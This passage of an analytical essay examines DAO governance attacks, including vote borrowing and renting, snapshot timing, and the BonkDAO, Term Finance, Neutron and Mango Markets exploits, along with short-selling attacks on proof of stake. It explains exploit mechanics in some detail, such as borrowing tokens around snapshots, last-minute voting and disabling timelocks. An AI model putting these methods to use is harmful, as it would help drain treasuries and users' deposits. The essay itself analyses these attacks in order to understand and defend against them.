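People can also borrow tokens for days or weeks by posting collateral. Feichtinger and colleagues point out that the borrower takes no price risk. Someone who borrows 1,000 tokens owes 1,000 tokens, whatever they are worth, so if the price halves, the value of the debt halves too. The lender bears the loss, because the tokens they get back are worth half as much. Borrowers can therefore vote while lenders bear the price risk, much as in empty voting by company shareholders.

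In *[Urgent] Flash Loans and securing the Maker Protocol*, a discussion on Maker's forum after BProtocol's vote, one participant suggested making voters lock up their MKR for a day or a week, so that the risk of a change in its price would deter borrowers. But a longer lock doesn't expose borrowers to a fall in price, for the reason above. It makes them pay more interest and ties up their collateral, and as another participant warned, it may also put off honest voters.

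The suggestion would work against people who borrow dollars to buy tokens. They owe a fixed number of dollars, so a fall in the token's price hurts them as it would any other owner, unless they can walk away from the debt. Beanstalk's attacker borrowed mostly dollars and avoided this risk only by repaying the loan within the same transaction.

The best-known cases of ordinary token loans in DAO votes involve Justin Sun, the founder of the blockchain Tron. Feichtinger and colleagues describe two alleged attempts. In early 2022, Sun apparently borrowed a large amount of MKR to sway a vote at Maker, but returned the tokens without voting after people noticed. A few days later, a similar attempt with borrowed COMP, the token of the lending DAO Compound, also failed.

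### Renting votes

People can also rent votes without borrowing the tokens. On Paladin, a vote-lending service that Feichtinger and colleagues studied, holders put their tokens into a pool and other people pay a fee to use the votes. A program holds the tokens and doesn't let renters withdraw them, so renters need no collateral. Paladin offered too few votes for an attack that relied on it alone.

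A similar service, LobbyFi, became important in Arbitrum, a DAO that governs a network for cheaper Ethereum transactions. Holders delegate their tokens to LobbyFi, which sells the votes. blocmates' *Arbitrum DAO Governance Faces Scrutiny Following Vote Delegation via LobbyFi* (2025) reports that in April 2025 a buyer paid 5 ether, about $10,000, for the votes of 19.3 million tokens worth $6.5 million. That was about 0.15% of the tokens' value. The votes helped a candidate win a seat on an oversight committee that paid 66 ether. If the committee made bad decisions, the token owners would bear the loss.

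Owners would sell votes so cheaply partly because passive holders can earn money from votes they weren't using, according to *An Analysis of the Role of Vote Buying in DAO Governance*. Feichtinger and colleagues add that a small holder has little influence on the result, so it can be rational to sell for very little. Suppose 10,000 people each own $1,000 worth of tokens, and an attack would halve the price. Together they would lose $5 million. But each knows that their own votes almost certainly won't decide the result, so each might accept a dollar, and the attacker could buy all the votes for $10,000.

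In the Arbitrum Foundation's *DAO Discussion* of vote-buying services, one participant described LobbyFi as the largest delegate in the DAO, with nearly 20 million votes. The group blockful bought LobbyFi's votes in an election for Arbitrum's Security Council, which has emergency powers over the network. Blockful called the purchase a stress test, and a reply in *[DAO Discussion] Governance Security* put the price at 1.4 ether.

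Some Arbitrum delegates opposed banning LobbyFi, and one argued that the lasting solution was to get other delegates more involved. A ban would also be hard to enforce. LobbyFi sells votes openly, but researchers have built prototypes of "Dark DAOs", programs that would buy votes in secret. Feichtinger and colleagues knew of none in use in 2024.

Ordinary delegates also vote with tokens they don't own. In three of the 26 DAOs that Feichtinger and colleagues examined, a single delegate had most of the delegated votes. They note that bribing a delegate could be much cheaper than bribing the tokens' owners, because the briber wouldn't have to compensate the delegate for a fall in the tokens' price. Exchanges that hold tokens for customers are in a similar position, and some voted with customers' coins on the Steem blockchain.

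### Counting votes from an earlier moment

The standard defense against flash loans is to count votes from a snapshot of token balances. Veridise's *Flash loan governance vulnerability* defines the weakness as measuring votes by current balances instead of by a snapshot taken before voting opens. Snapshots work because a borrower takes out and repays a flash loan in a single transaction, which always falls within one block, so the balances recorded at the end of that block don't include the borrowed tokens.

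If Beanstalk had used a snapshot, its attacker would have needed to hold about $1 billion in pool shares for longer than one transaction. Someone with $212,000 could not have done this, because a flash loan cannot last that long and an ordinary loan would have required collateral. The attacker would also have been exposed to changes in the price of Beans while holding the shares.

A snapshot is much less useful against someone who can post collateral and borrow the voting token itself. They can borrow the tokens shortly before the snapshot and return them shortly after. At 5% interest a year, borrowing $100 million worth of tokens for an hour costs about $570. The time of the snapshot is usually easy to predict because it comes a fixed number of blocks after a proposal is submitted, and borrowers can choose that time by submitting the proposal themselves. The main limits are how much collateral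 the borrower has and how many tokens are available to borrow.

*Balancing Security and Liquidity* (2025) proposes a time-weighted snapshot instead. If a DAO counted each voter's average balance over thirty days, tokens borrowed for an hour would carry almost no weight. To get full weight for the $100 million, the borrower would have to hold the loan for all thirty days, which would cost about $410,000. That raises the direct cost and gives other members time to notice, but the borrower still has no exposure.

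Neither kind of snapshot affects rented votes. The token holders may have owned their tokens for years and delegated the votes to LobbyFi long before the proposal appeared. The buyer can pay after the snapshot because LobbyFi already has the votes and only has to decide how to cast them.

A badly timed snapshot can also hinder people defending a DAO. Feichtinger and colleagues found that many DAOs take the snapshot one block after a proposal is submitted, which is about twelve seconds on Ethereum. That delay is enough to stop flash loans. But in many DAOs, tokens count only if their owners delegated them, to themselves or someone else, before the snapshot. Owners who hadn't done so and learn of a hostile proposal a minute later cannot use their tokens against it.

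A snapshot also doesn't stop someone who buys the tokens and keeps them for a few days. Such a buyer can have a real stake when the votes are counted, if only briefly. Dotan, Yaish and colleagues (2023), in *The Vulnerable Nature of Decentralized Governance in DeFi*, traced the holdings of people who submitted proposals at Aave, another DAO. Some held the tokens only long enough to submit their own proposal and vote on it, then moved them elsewhere. Dotan and colleagues linked this behaviour to proposals that passed by large majorities and that the community later reversed because they harmed the platform.

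## Buying control for less than it can take

Someone who buys voting tokens and keeps them loses money if the price falls. Attackers who buy tokens to win a vote are therefore a fair test of premise 2, that the stake is worth more than what its owner could take from the system. But unlike most large owners, they choose how much to own with the vote in mind, and they have no reason to buy more than they need to win.

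### BonkDAO

BONK is a memecoin, a token that people trade mostly as a joke or a gamble. BonkDAO controlled a large treasury of BONK and voted through Realms, a platform that hundreds of DAOs on the Solana blockchain use. According to Rekt's *BonkDAO*, submitting a proposal required only 100 million BONK, worth about $440. The quorum was about 880 billion BONK, or 1% of the supply. BonkDAO had no timelock, so a proposal took effect as soon as it passed.

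On 30 June 2026 an anonymous wallet submitted a proposal called "Sowellian BonkDAO". *BonkDAO Treasury Drained in Governance Attack* (Le, 2026) quotes its promise to install a new council and "rebuild from the ashes". The proposal also said that everyone who voted yes would be eligible for some BONK. Its two instructions to the software were to add some metadata and to send 4,426,104,450,305 BONK, nearly the whole treasury, to an address the attacker controlled.

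The proposal was public for six days. On 4 and 5 July a second wallet bought BONK on two exchanges and borrowed more through a lending program. On 6 July, shortly before voting closed, it cast 882 billion votes. The DAO had about 18,000 members, but only six other wallets voted, and the votes against came to less than 1 billion. The proposal beat the quorum by about 2.4 billion BONK, worth roughly $11,000. The treasury was empty within the same block.

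Estimates of the cost differ. Halborn, a security company, says the attacker spent about $4.4 million. Hypernative's *The Bonk DAO Governance Drain* (2026) values the votes at $4.09 million. The Defiant's *BonkDAO Attacker Moves $19M Loot Into New 'BONK 2.0' DAO* cites an estimate by the analytics company Chainalysis that the wallet bought $8 million worth of BONK and borrowed the rest, while Le includes the loans in the $8 million. Either way, $8 million is about twice what 882 billion BONK was worth. The wallet may have acquired more than it voted with, since it later sold $5.3 million worth.

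### How far the price would have had to fall

BonkDAO put its loss at about $20 million. If the attacker spent $4.4 million, their stake was worth only 22% of what they took, and premise 2 was false.

The treasury consisted of BONK, so a fall in the price would have reduced the take as well as the stake. Just after the vote, the attacker had about $24.4 million in BONK. If d is the fraction by which the price falls, they would have broken even, in millions of dollars, when

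24.4 × (1 − d) = 4.4

The price of BONK would have had to fall by about 82% to wipe out the attacker's gain. The Block's *BonkDAO loses $20 million following 'malicious governance proposal' attack* (2026) reported a fall of just over 9% that day, and Le put it at 11.7% the next day. After the larger fall, the attacker's BONK was still worth about $21.5 million, a gain of about $17 million. Premise 4, that capture destroys the stake's value, was therefore false too, probably because people who bought BONK as a joke never cared much what BonkDAO did.

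Most of that gain was unrealized. The stolen tokens were about 5% of all BONK, so selling them quickly would have pushed the price down. The exchanges Upbit and Kraken also paused BONK deposits and withdrawals. The attacker sent $188,000 worth to an exchange and moved the remaining $19 million or so into a multi-signature wallet, which needs approval from several keyholders. Chainalysis named this wallet "BONK 2.0".

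The attacker also reduced the risk on the voting tokens. They had borrowed some of them and owed that debt in BONK, so a lower price would have made it cheaper to repay. They began selling the tokens about an hour after the vote, seven hours before BonkDAO announced the theft.

Feichtinger and colleagues left out a DAO's own tokens when they judged whether an attack would be profitable, so by their test BonkDAO had almost nothing to steal. But the test assumes that the token's price collapses after an attack.

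All the BONK in existence was worth about $385 million, almost twenty times as much as BonkDAO's treasury. Phil Fogel, co-founder of a company that works on token risk, was therefore not quite right to call the attack a "hostile takeover of an entity trading below its liquidation value" (quoted in Castro, 2026, *Exploit or Just Lax Governance?*). BONK's owners as a group had far more to lose than anyone could take from the treasury, but BonkDAO's rules let someone with 1% of the tokens take all of it.

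The attacker's stake was too small to deter the attack, so only an expected penalty of around $17 million would have done so. Patrick Quinn, a lawyer whom Castro interviewed, said courts would almost certainly undo a similar vote by a company shareholder. Token holders in a DAO might sue for fraud or theft, but they may find it harder to show that the attacker owed the other members any duty. When Rekt wrote its account, nobody had identified or charged the attacker.

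### Other purchases in 2026

BonkDAO's attacker paid a high price compared with others that year.

| System | Month | Cost of votes | Within reach | Taken | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moonwell | March | $1,800 | $1.08 million | – | Attacker pushed a hostile proposal |
| BonkDAO | July | $4.4 million | $20 million | $20 million | Attacker moved most of the BONK to a new wallet |
| Term Finance | August | $951 | At least $8.5 million | $8.5 million | Term stopped deposits and revoked governance roles |
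| Neutron | September | $20,200 | $9.5 million | $1.8 million | Two blockchains halted |
| Hifi | October | – | At least $1 million | About $1 million | Attacker gained control and created 25 million new tokens |

The Moonwell figures come from The Block's *DeFi lending protocol Term Finance loses an estimated $8.5 million* (2026), and the Hifi figures come from EconoTimes' *Hifi Finance Vote Gave Attacker DAO Control*.

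The cost of the Term attack is uncertain. Whale Alert's *Term Labs governance attack drains $8.5M after attacker buys control* (2026) puts it at $951. Sawinyh (2026), in *Term Finance*, found from blockchain records that the attacker deposited half an ether, worth about $1,200 on the day of the theft.

Neutron was a blockchain whose token, NTRN, gave holders votes over two financial applications, Astroport and Drop. White reports in *Projects on the defunct Neutron chain lose $1.8 million to governance attack* that an attacker bought enough NTRN to pass a vote giving them control of both applications, which together held $9.5 million.

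For each dollar spent on votes, an attacker could take about $4.50 at BonkDAO, $470 at Neutron, $600 at Moonwell and almost $9,000 at Term. Except at BonkDAO, the stakes were too small for a fall in price to matter. Neutron's attacker, for example, would have lost $20,200 if NTRN had become worthless.

### Why control gets cheap

One reason is that few people vote. Feichtinger and colleagues looked at the last five votes in each of 26 DAOs as of March 2024 and found that, on average, only 5% of all tokens were used to vote. Most of these DAOs count only tokens that their owners have delegated, and even among delegated tokens turnout averaged 34%. An attacker therefore only has to outvote the tokens that other people use, and may have to buy only enough to reach the quorum.

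If the rules fix a quorum as a number of tokens, its dollar cost also falls with the token's price. In July 2026, BONK was about 93% below its peak. At the peak price, the quorum of 880 billion BONK would have cost about $51 million, more than ten times what the attacker spent, and a treasury of the same 4.4 trillion BONK would have been worth about $257 million. The treasury was worth about five times as much as the quorum at either price, so the fall in price made the attack affordable to more people but no more profitable per dollar.

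A fall in a DAO's token price matters more when the DAO controls other assets, because votes get cheaper while the assets an attacker could take keep their value. Ampleforth, one of the 26 DAOs, had other assets worth about five times as much as all its delegated tokens. But buying that many tokens would have driven up their price, because the two main exchanges on Ethereum had less than a tenth of that number available. Feichtinger and colleagues warn that their figures leave out centralised exchanges, where BonkDAO's attacker bought tokens.

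The difference can be large. In July 2022, tokens in Yam Finance, a DAO with a $3.1 million treasury, traded at 11 cents, while each token's share of the treasury was worth 25 cents. Someone who could have bought half the tokens at that price and taken the whole treasury would have received 50 cents for every 11 cents spent, even if the tokens then became worthless. Holders voted to let people exchange tokens for their share of the treasury, but the team called for a new vote. A few days later, an attacker submitted a disguised proposal to seize the treasury, and the team cancelled it.

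When a treasury is worth more than the tokens that control it, the token holders can remove the temptation to capture it by dividing it among themselves. DigixDAO's holders did this when they voted to dissolve the organisation and return its ether to everyone in proportion to their tokens.

Existing voters may also be tempted to attack without buying anything. Feichtinger and colleagues calculate that once a treasury's other assets are worth more than half as much as the delegated tokens, voters with a bare majority of those tokens could take more than that majority is worth. The researchers knew of no such attack.

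Measuring only the treasury can miss customers' money. Feichtinger and colleagues recorded Hifi's treasury as worth nothing in 2024, but the attacker took about $1 million in collateral in 2026. Term's attacker also took customers' deposits. Depositors may have no votes, and their deposits can grow while the governance token loses value.

### Selling or bargaining before the result

Indexed Finance was a DAO for managing investment portfolios. Interest in it declined after a hack in 2021, but its timelock program still held various tokens. Feichtinger and colleagues describe two attempts in November 2023 to take these tokens.

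Within ten hours, the first attacker bought the governance token, NDX, submitted a proposal giving themselves control of the tokens, voted for it, and sold their NDX. They sold before voting ended, so they had no stake left by the time the result could affect the price. Selling also left them with so few tokens that anyone could have cancelled the proposal, but nobody did. One of the founders appealed for help, and other holders narrowly voted the proposal down.

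The members feared another attempt, so they proposed moving the tokens to a program that nobody controlled, where no one could ever retrieve them. A day later, a second attacker submitted a takeover proposal and had enough NDX to pass it. But the attacker had bought the NDX after voting began on the members' proposal, so they could not use it to block that proposal. If both proposals passed, the members' would take effect first and leave nothing to steal.

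Neither side wanted to destroy the tokens. They negotiated through messages attached to Ethereum transactions, and the attacker withdrew in return for about $10,000. The members' threat was believable because they expected to lose the tokens anyway. Carrying it out would have left the attacker with nothing to take, which was a much better deterrent than a fall in the price of NDX.

### Two counts of the attacks

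Feichtinger and colleagues collected 28 incidents by searching papers, audits, news reports and posts, and by asking experts. In 14 of them, someone used tokens they had bought, borrowed or already owned. Not every incident was deliberate. In one, a bug on Tally's voting website recorded votes against proposals as votes in favour.

*On Exercising Governance Power in Decentralized Autonomous Organizations* reclassifies the same 28 incidents, so its count is not independent evidence. It labels 16 as governance attacks because different voting rules would have prevented them. Six of these exploited bugs in the governance code, and the other ten are the token acquisitions. Five of those ten failed, in DAOs where a trusted party could block the proposal.

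Neither count shows how often a stake deters capture. Someone who could have taken over a DAO but decided against it leaves no evidence, and some failed attempts probably went unnoticed too.

Ten cases are also too few to show that vetoes are the only defence that works. Voters defeated the first attacks on Indexed Finance and on another DAO, Build Finance. At Build Finance, though, the failed attempt cost the attacker little. They moved their tokens to a different wallet and submitted a second proposal the next day, which nobody noticed, and made about $470,000.

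A more patient attacker took over Synthetify, a DAO on Solana that had been inactive for most of a year. Over two months in 2023, they submitted more than twenty meaningless proposals to see whether anyone was watching. Nobody else voted on any of them, so the attacker submitted a proposal that took the DAO's funds.

### Delays and vetoes

Other DAOs besides BonkDAO also had no timelock. *On Exercising Governance Power in Decentralized Autonomous Organizations* examined 48 DAOs with some of the largest treasuries in May 2024. Half of them voted directly on a blockchain, and nine of those had no delay before a successful proposal took effect. The others waited one to three days.

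A delay helps only if people can do something with the time. Depositors can withdraw their money, but token holders usually can't withdraw their share of a treasury. They can sell their tokens, which only passes the loss to the buyer. To save the treasury, someone has to be able to cancel the proposal or pass another one first.

At Term Finance, the attacker switched the delay off. Term's vaults pooled customers' money, and professional managers decided where to lend it. The managers often needed to change settings and few customers voted, so Term let a change go ahead unless customers vetoed it. A second safeguard then delayed the change for about seven days.

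Sawinyh reconstructed the attack. On 17 August the attacker made the half-ether deposit and, within minutes, submitted a proposal with the same standard description as the managers' earlier ones. Its 17 instructions included the attacker's payout address six times. Nobody vetoed it in six days. The attacker triggered the proposal twelve seconds after voting closed. The first instruction set the seven-day delay to zero, and the others called in the vault's loans and sent the money to the attacker, all in one transaction. About twenty minutes later, a second wallet took $1.68 million from five other vaults, using proposals whose title was just three dots.

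Accounts differ on whether the attacker had a majority. Sawinyh, writing on the day of the attack, found that the attacker had only 0.017% of the main vault's shares and concluded that they had not needed a majority. Ten days later, Anmol (2026) wrote in *Term Labs $8.5M Governance Takeover Exploit (Explained)* that the attacker had a majority because almost no other customers had "wrapped" their shares (converted them into another token). These accounts are compatible if only wrapped shares carried votes, since a tiny fraction of the shares could then carry most of the votes.

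BlockSec, a security company, adds that nobody could cancel a proposal during the delay. Even if the seven-day delay had remained in force, customers could have done little except withdraw. Sawinyh suggests that any change to the delay should also be delayed, or that voters should not be able to change it.

Last-minute voting, which the attackers at BonkDAO and Hifi both used, leaves defenders even less time. Four of the 48 DAOs have rules against it. Lido accepts only votes against a proposal on the last day, while Frax, Angle and Origin add two days if a proposal reaches its quorum late. The other 44 had no such protection, and 15 DAOs had nobody who could block a harmful proposal. Seven, including Uniswap and Gitcoin, had both weaknesses and also let people vote with tokens they had just bought.

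A veto is useful only if its holder is paying attention. At Yuan Finance in 2021, the original developers could veto proposals but missed one from an attacker who had bought 4% of the tokens. The attacker created new tokens and used them to take about $280,000 from exchange pools. The developers did block later attempts on the treasury.

Hypernative describes a better-prepared defence at hyUSD, a token project that had been dormant for over a year. In 2026 someone proposed replacing two of its core programs with unknown code. Hypernative's monitoring software alerted the development team, which warned other holders. They gathered enough votes to defeat the proposal, and the attacker gave up within 24 hours. Hypernative sells that software, so it has an interest in telling this story, but the case shows that ordinary votes can stop an attack if people notice it in time.

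A veto can also override what most voters want. At the lending DAO Venus in 2021, a proposal to hand power to a new group promised its supporters $29 million in tokens. It won a majority, but the developers cancelled it. The power to block a payment is less dangerous than the power to make one, but members still have to trust whoever holds the veto.

### Halting a blockchain

After the Neutron attack, the people who ran the blockchains intervened. Neutron stopped soon after the theft, but the attacker had already moved some of the money to other blockchains, including Cosmos Hub, whose currency is ATOM. Cosmos Hub's validators, the participants who add its blocks, also stopped that chain for about 24 hours. During the halt, they moved about 1.73 million ATOM from the attacker's wallet to one controlled by a group of validator companies. The attacker kept only the $1.8 million already moved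 to Ethereum.

The halts therefore protected most of the $9.5 million, but Cosmos Hub's other users could not make transactions for a day. The halts also showed that validators acting together can take coins from a wallet without its owner's consent. Validators could use this power against anyone, so users have to trust them to use it only against thieves.

### Whether these projects were simply neglected

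One could object that these attackers picked abandoned projects, and that a committed owner with a large stake would have kept watch and behaved differently. The attackers often did pick such projects. Neutron had gone into maintenance mode in June, Synthetify was inactive, and few people still followed Indexed Finance. Term was still developing its product and had launched a new version that same month, but almost nobody took part in votes on its vaults.

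BonkDAO is harder to dismiss because BONK was still worth hundreds of millions of dollars and some exchange-traded funds held it. According to a 2024 CoinDesk story that Coinlive relayed, BonkDAO had a 12-person council and was the largest holder of BONK. In July 2026 its treasury still held five times as many tokens as the attacker voted with. The tally of votes against shows that nobody used those tokens to oppose the proposal, so the largest stake in the system did not protect it.

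An attentive owner with a little over 1% of all BONK could have defeated the attack by voting no. But that would be a case of a large owner stopping someone else's attack, while the argument about stakes is supposed to explain why a large owner would not attack the system in the first place.

The BonkDAO figures support the argument. Someone holding half of all BONK would have had a stake worth about $190 million. They would in effect have already owned half of the treasury, so they could have taken only about $10 million from the other holders. A price fall of about 5% would have wiped out that gain, and the actual fall was about twice as large. With the same treasury and price fall, they would have lost more than $10 million by taking the treasury, while the holder of 1% gained about $17 million by doing so.

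## Hedged and short positions and the Mango Markets exploit

Someone who owned half of all BONK would have lost money by emptying BonkDAO's treasury, but only if they were still exposed to the fall in BONK's price. Premise 3 is that a holder cannot remove this exposure before the price falls. A holder who wants to keep the tokens and their votes can try to remove it by taking a short position, or by borrowing on terms that leave the lender with the loss.

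Mango Markets was a trading and lending platform on the Solana blockchain, governed by a DAO with a token called MNGO. On 11 October 2022, a trader named Avraham Eisenberg took more than $100 million from the platform in about half an hour by manipulating prices, which required no votes. The DAO voted only afterwards, on how much he would give back. But the exploit is the clearest example of how little a losing position costs its holder when other people have to cover the loss.

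### Two accounts, one contract

According to a 2025 opinion by Judge Arun Subramanian, who presided over Eisenberg's criminal trial, Eisenberg put about $5 million into each of two Mango accounts and traded a perpetual future on MNGO between them. One account took the long side, which gains when the price rises, and the other took the short side.

He then bought MNGO on other exchanges, spending about $3 million, according to Blockworks. Mango's price feed followed those exchanges, so the reported price rose sharply and the long account showed an enormous profit. Mango let customers borrow against a profit before they had cashed it in, so Eisenberg borrowed other customers' deposits through the long account and withdrew them.

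He then sold MNGO, and its price crashed. The short account now showed a profit, so he borrowed against that too. He abandoned both accounts without repaying the loans. Estimates of what he took range from $110 million to $117 million.

### Who paid for the losing side

The two accounts made a profit between them even though they held opposite sides of the same contract, where one side gains exactly what the other loses. An example with invented numbers shows why.

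Suppose each account holds $5 million, and the contract covers 400 million tokens at 4 cents each. If the price rises to 40 cents, the long account gains $144 million and the short account owes $144 million. But the short account holds only $5 million, and nobody can make the trader add more, so the other $139 million of the gain isn't backed by any money. If the platform still accepts the whole gain as collateral, the trader can borrow other customers' money against it.

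With these numbers, the two accounts together make a profit once the price moves more than 1.25 cents in either direction, because the losing account's loss stops at $5 million while the other account's gain keeps growing.

Economists call this *limited liability*, meaning that a person can lose only what they put in. Shareholders have it too, because a bankrupt company's creditors cannot take their houses. Limited liability protects a person against large losses, as a hedge does. The other party to an ordinary hedge agrees to take on the risk, usually for a price, but Mango's customers took on Eisenberg's without knowing it.

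A large owner can get similar protection from a loan. An owner with $50 million worth of tokens might borrow $30 million against them from a lender who can claim only the tokens if the owner defaults. If the price falls by 30%, the tokens are still worth $35 million, so the owner repays the loan and bears the full $15 million loss. If the price falls by 90%, the tokens are worth $5 million, so the owner keeps the $30 million, gives up the tokens, and loses $20 million instead of $45 million.

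Suppose this owner could take $25 million by capturing the system, but doing so would cut the price by 90%. The $45 million loss would deter them if they had no loan, but with the loan they would come out $5 million ahead. The loan protects the owner only against a very large fall in price, but the argument that a large stake deters capture relies on such a fall.

Lending programs are designed to sell the collateral before its value drops below the debt. If the sale happens in time, whoever buys the tokens bears the rest of the loss instead of the lender. The borrower still keeps the $30 million, so this safeguard does not restore the deterrent.

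### The vote on what to return

After the exploit, Eisenberg used Mango's voting system to bargain. *DeFi Platform Mango Loses $117 Million in Smart Contract Exploit* (2022), an analysis by the Canadian law firm McMillan, describes two proposals. In the first, he offered to return tokens worth $46 million if he could keep $70 million as a "bounty" and the DAO promised not to seek criminal charges or freeze his assets. The proposal needed about 100 million votes to reach its quorum. Eisenberg voted for it with more than 33 million tokens acquired in the exploit, but it fell 66.7 million votes short.

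The people running Mango then made a counter-offer. Eisenberg would return about $67 million and keep $47 million, and token holders would give up any claims against him and not pursue a criminal investigation. He voted for this proposal too. The Block's *Mango Markets community set to approve $47 million deal with hacker* (2022) reported that it reached its quorum on 14 October, three days after the exploit. It passed, and Eisenberg sent the money back. Blockworks estimated that his group had roughly $32 million left after his costs.

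The deal also shifted the $47 million loss from depositors to the DAO's token holders, because the DAO agreed to repay depositors in full from its treasury. Many token holders were furious. A hacker who reveals a flaw to a company or DAO is usually paid around 10% of the money at risk, but Eisenberg was keeping about 40%. One voter suggested giving him back his costs, perhaps $15 million, plus $10 million.

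Calling this the capture of a DAO would overstate what happened. Eisenberg's tokens came to a third of the quorum, and he lost when other holders didn't support him. Feichtinger and colleagues classify Mango as a weakness in the lending program that spread to the DAO. But he could still use tokens he had got at his victims' expense to vote on whether they would forgive him.

### The penalty

A person who cares only about money would not return $67 million without getting something for it. Eisenberg's name was circulating within days, and he faced lawsuits, frozen assets and prosecution. These are part of F, the expected penalty in the condition for capture to be profitable, and the settlement looks like an attempt to reduce F. Beanstalk's attacker, who was unidentified and had hidden the money's trail, made no such deal.

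The DAO could not protect Eisenberg from prosecution, because a vote of token holders does not bind a prosecutor. McMillan also pointed out that courts often refuse to enforce promises to keep quiet about a crime. In April 2024, after a ten-day trial, a jury convicted Eisenberg of commodities fraud, commodities manipulation and wire fraud. The U.S. Department of Justice described the case as its first about manipulating a cryptocurrency on the open market.

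On 23 May 2025 Subramanian threw out all three convictions. He vacated the two commodities convictions because of where the trial had taken place. Venable's *Venue Fatal in Crypto Fraud Case* (2025) explains that prosecutors had to show that an essential part of the crimes happened in the Southern District of New York. They pointed to a company with staff in Manhattan that worked for AscendEX, one of the exchanges where Eisenberg had pushed up the price, and to an investor in Poughkeepsie who had tried and failed to withdraw MNGO. The judge decided this wasn't enough. Bloomberg Law's *Crypto Trader's Convictions Vacated in Mango Markets Fraud Case* (2025) noted that the Justice Department could still consider another prosecution, because he had not acquitted Eisenberg of these two charges.

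Subramanian did acquit him of wire fraud, because that charge requires a false statement and the judge could not find one. DL News' *Prosecutors appeal acquittal of Mango Markets exploiter Avraham Eisenberg* quotes his reasoning. Mango had no terms of service, and the trial produced no evidence that it required users to promise repayment. "There was just the word 'borrow,'" he wrote. Eisenberg had not lied about his collateral either, since the platform calculated its value automatically.

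Prosecutors appealed, and in a brief dated 22 December 2025 they argued that the ordinary meaning of "borrow" includes an intention to repay. They added that Mango's user guide contained instructions for borrowers to pay interest and keep their accounts solvent until they repaid. They also argued that code had not replaced human judgment at Mango, because people could change or pause the program and did so after the exploit.

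The legal dispute is therefore about whether pressing "borrow" creates a duty to repay. If it doesn't, a trader who abandons a losing account has broken no promise and can lose only the deposit, which is why the exploit was cheap. A platform could reduce this problem by writing the duty into its terms. But the missing terms did not excuse everything Eisenberg did. According to WilmerHale's *Reversals of Fraud Charges Highlight Difficulties in Bringing Market Manipulation Cases* (2025), the court judged his trades on other exchanges by their effect on the wider market, regardless of Mango's rules or lack of them.

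When prosecutors filed their brief, more than three years after the exploit, no conviction for it stood. Eisenberg was in prison for possessing child sexual abuse material, which investigators had found when they arrested him over Mango. A jury had convicted him on every count in the Mango case, but a judge had reversed all the convictions, partly for reasons as accidental as where a contractor's employees worked. Anyone planning something similar would therefore have had a hard time putting a number on F.

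Bloomberg's *Mango Markets DAO Members Vote in Favor of SEC Settlement* (2024) reported that Mango's token holders approved a settlement with the US Securities and Exchange Commission that included a fine, although the agency had not charged the platform. Regulators can therefore penalize a DAO, but a fine falls on all its holders in proportion to their tokens. A holder with 5% of the tokens bears only 5% of the fine, even if they expect to gain a lot from breaking the rules.

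### Voting on a loss that someone else will bear

Most hedges, unlike Eisenberg's, are ordinary contracts with willing counterparties, and they are mostly legal under company law. One example, from Hu and Black's case of empty voting, is the hedge fund Perry's hedge on its 9.9% stake in Mylan.

Suppose Mylan had overpaid by $100 million for King, the company it had agreed to buy. An ordinary owner of 9.9% of Mylan would have lost about $9.9 million, a good reason to vote against the deal. Perry would have lost nothing on its Mylan shares, and it would have gained $7 million on its seven million King shares for every extra dollar Mylan paid per King share.

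Perry could not have approved the deal with its votes alone, since the other shareholders had 90.1%. But Perry had become Mylan's largest shareholder and so, by the usual argument, had the most reason of any owner to protect the company. A list of shareholders shows how many votes each owner has, but not whether an owner has passed the risk to a bank.

A DAO's members have even less information, since they may not know who the largest holders are, let alone what contracts those holders have signed elsewhere. Borrowing votes also separates voting power from financial exposure, but hedged voters own their tokens, so a rule that requires ownership doesn't exclude them.

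### Shorting more than one owns

A holder who shorts more tokens than they own gains from wrecking the system. This is a particular problem for proof of stake, which is supposed to be safe because an attacker has to own a great many coins. Lee and Kim (2020), in *Proof-of-stake at stake*, challenged that reasoning with what they called a "predatory, destructive attack": the attacker uses the coins to damage the blockchain, and earns more from a short position than the coins lose. A later survey, *SoK: Security Analysis of Blockchain-based Cryptocurrency* (2025), sets out a short-selling attack in symbols. The attacker holds A coins, enough to control the blockchain, borrows another B coins and sells them at price i. The attacker then disrupts the blockchain, for instance by spending the same money twice, until the price drops to l, and buys back B coins for the lender. The profit is

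(i − l)(B − A)

The first bracket is the fall in price, and the second is the number of coins shorted (B) minus the number owned (A). The attacker breaks even if B equals A and makes money if B is larger, with a bigger profit the further the price falls.

Suppose there are 100 million coins at $1 each. Someone owns 20 million, which is enough to control the system because most holders take no part in running it. They borrow another 30 million and sell them for $30 million. Then, without stealing any coins, they use their control to damage the system so badly that the price halves. Their own coins lose $10 million in value, but they can replace the borrowed coins for $15 million. That gives them a $15 million profit on the short position and a net gain of $5 million.

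Here the term d(sV − h) in the condition for capture to be profitable is minus $5 million, so this holder profits from the collapse that is supposed to deter them.

The attack becomes harder if the blockchain's rules can destroy the attacker's coins as punishment. The attacker in the example would then lose all $20 million of coins and make $15 million on the short position. To break even, the attacker would need to short 40 million coins. The penalty still doesn't guarantee deterrence, because that short position is only twice the stake.

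Some formal work on blockchain security leaves such positions out. *The Economic Limits of Permissionless Consensus* (2024) analyzes when an attacker ends up worse off, but explicitly excludes gains from outside the blockchain, including those from short positions. This is a reasonable way to define how much a blockchain can punish an attacker, but it doesn't establish whether an attack would be profitable.

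An attacker may not need a large stake. Many owners of ether deposit it in *liquid staking pools*, which use it to help run Ethereum and give the owners a tradable token in return. Yang, Yaish and colleagues (2026), in *Your Loss is My Gain*, found that when a pool performed well, the return on its token tended to be higher afterwards. They trained software to find ways for an attacker with a small stake to disrupt a pool's performance while shorting its token. In their simulations, the attack on the major pools' tokens made money somewhat more than half the time. This result assumes that traders would react to sabotage as they have reacted to ordinary bad performance. The attacker's own stake hardly matters, because the damage falls mostly on other people's deposits.

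### Why a large short position is hard to build

Shorting 30 million coins in a real market is difficult, and several of the difficulties get worse as the position grows.

A holder who wants to hedge may find nobody to trade with. Feichtinger and colleagues say that an attacker who buys governance tokens could hedge with derivatives (contracts whose value depends on the token's price), but that few may be available for a given token. The alternative is to borrow tokens. The holder in the example would have to borrow 30 million of the 80 million that other people own, and many of those people will not be lending.

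Large trades also move the price against the trader. Selling 30 million coins pushes the price down, so the holder might get an average of 90 cents each, or $27 million in total. Buying them back after the attack pushes the price up, so the holder might pay an average of 55 cents each, or $16.5 million. The short position then makes $10.5 million instead of $15 million, which leaves only $500,000 after the $10 million loss on the holder's own coins. A month's interest on $30 million of borrowed coins, at 20% a year, would take about $490,000 of that.

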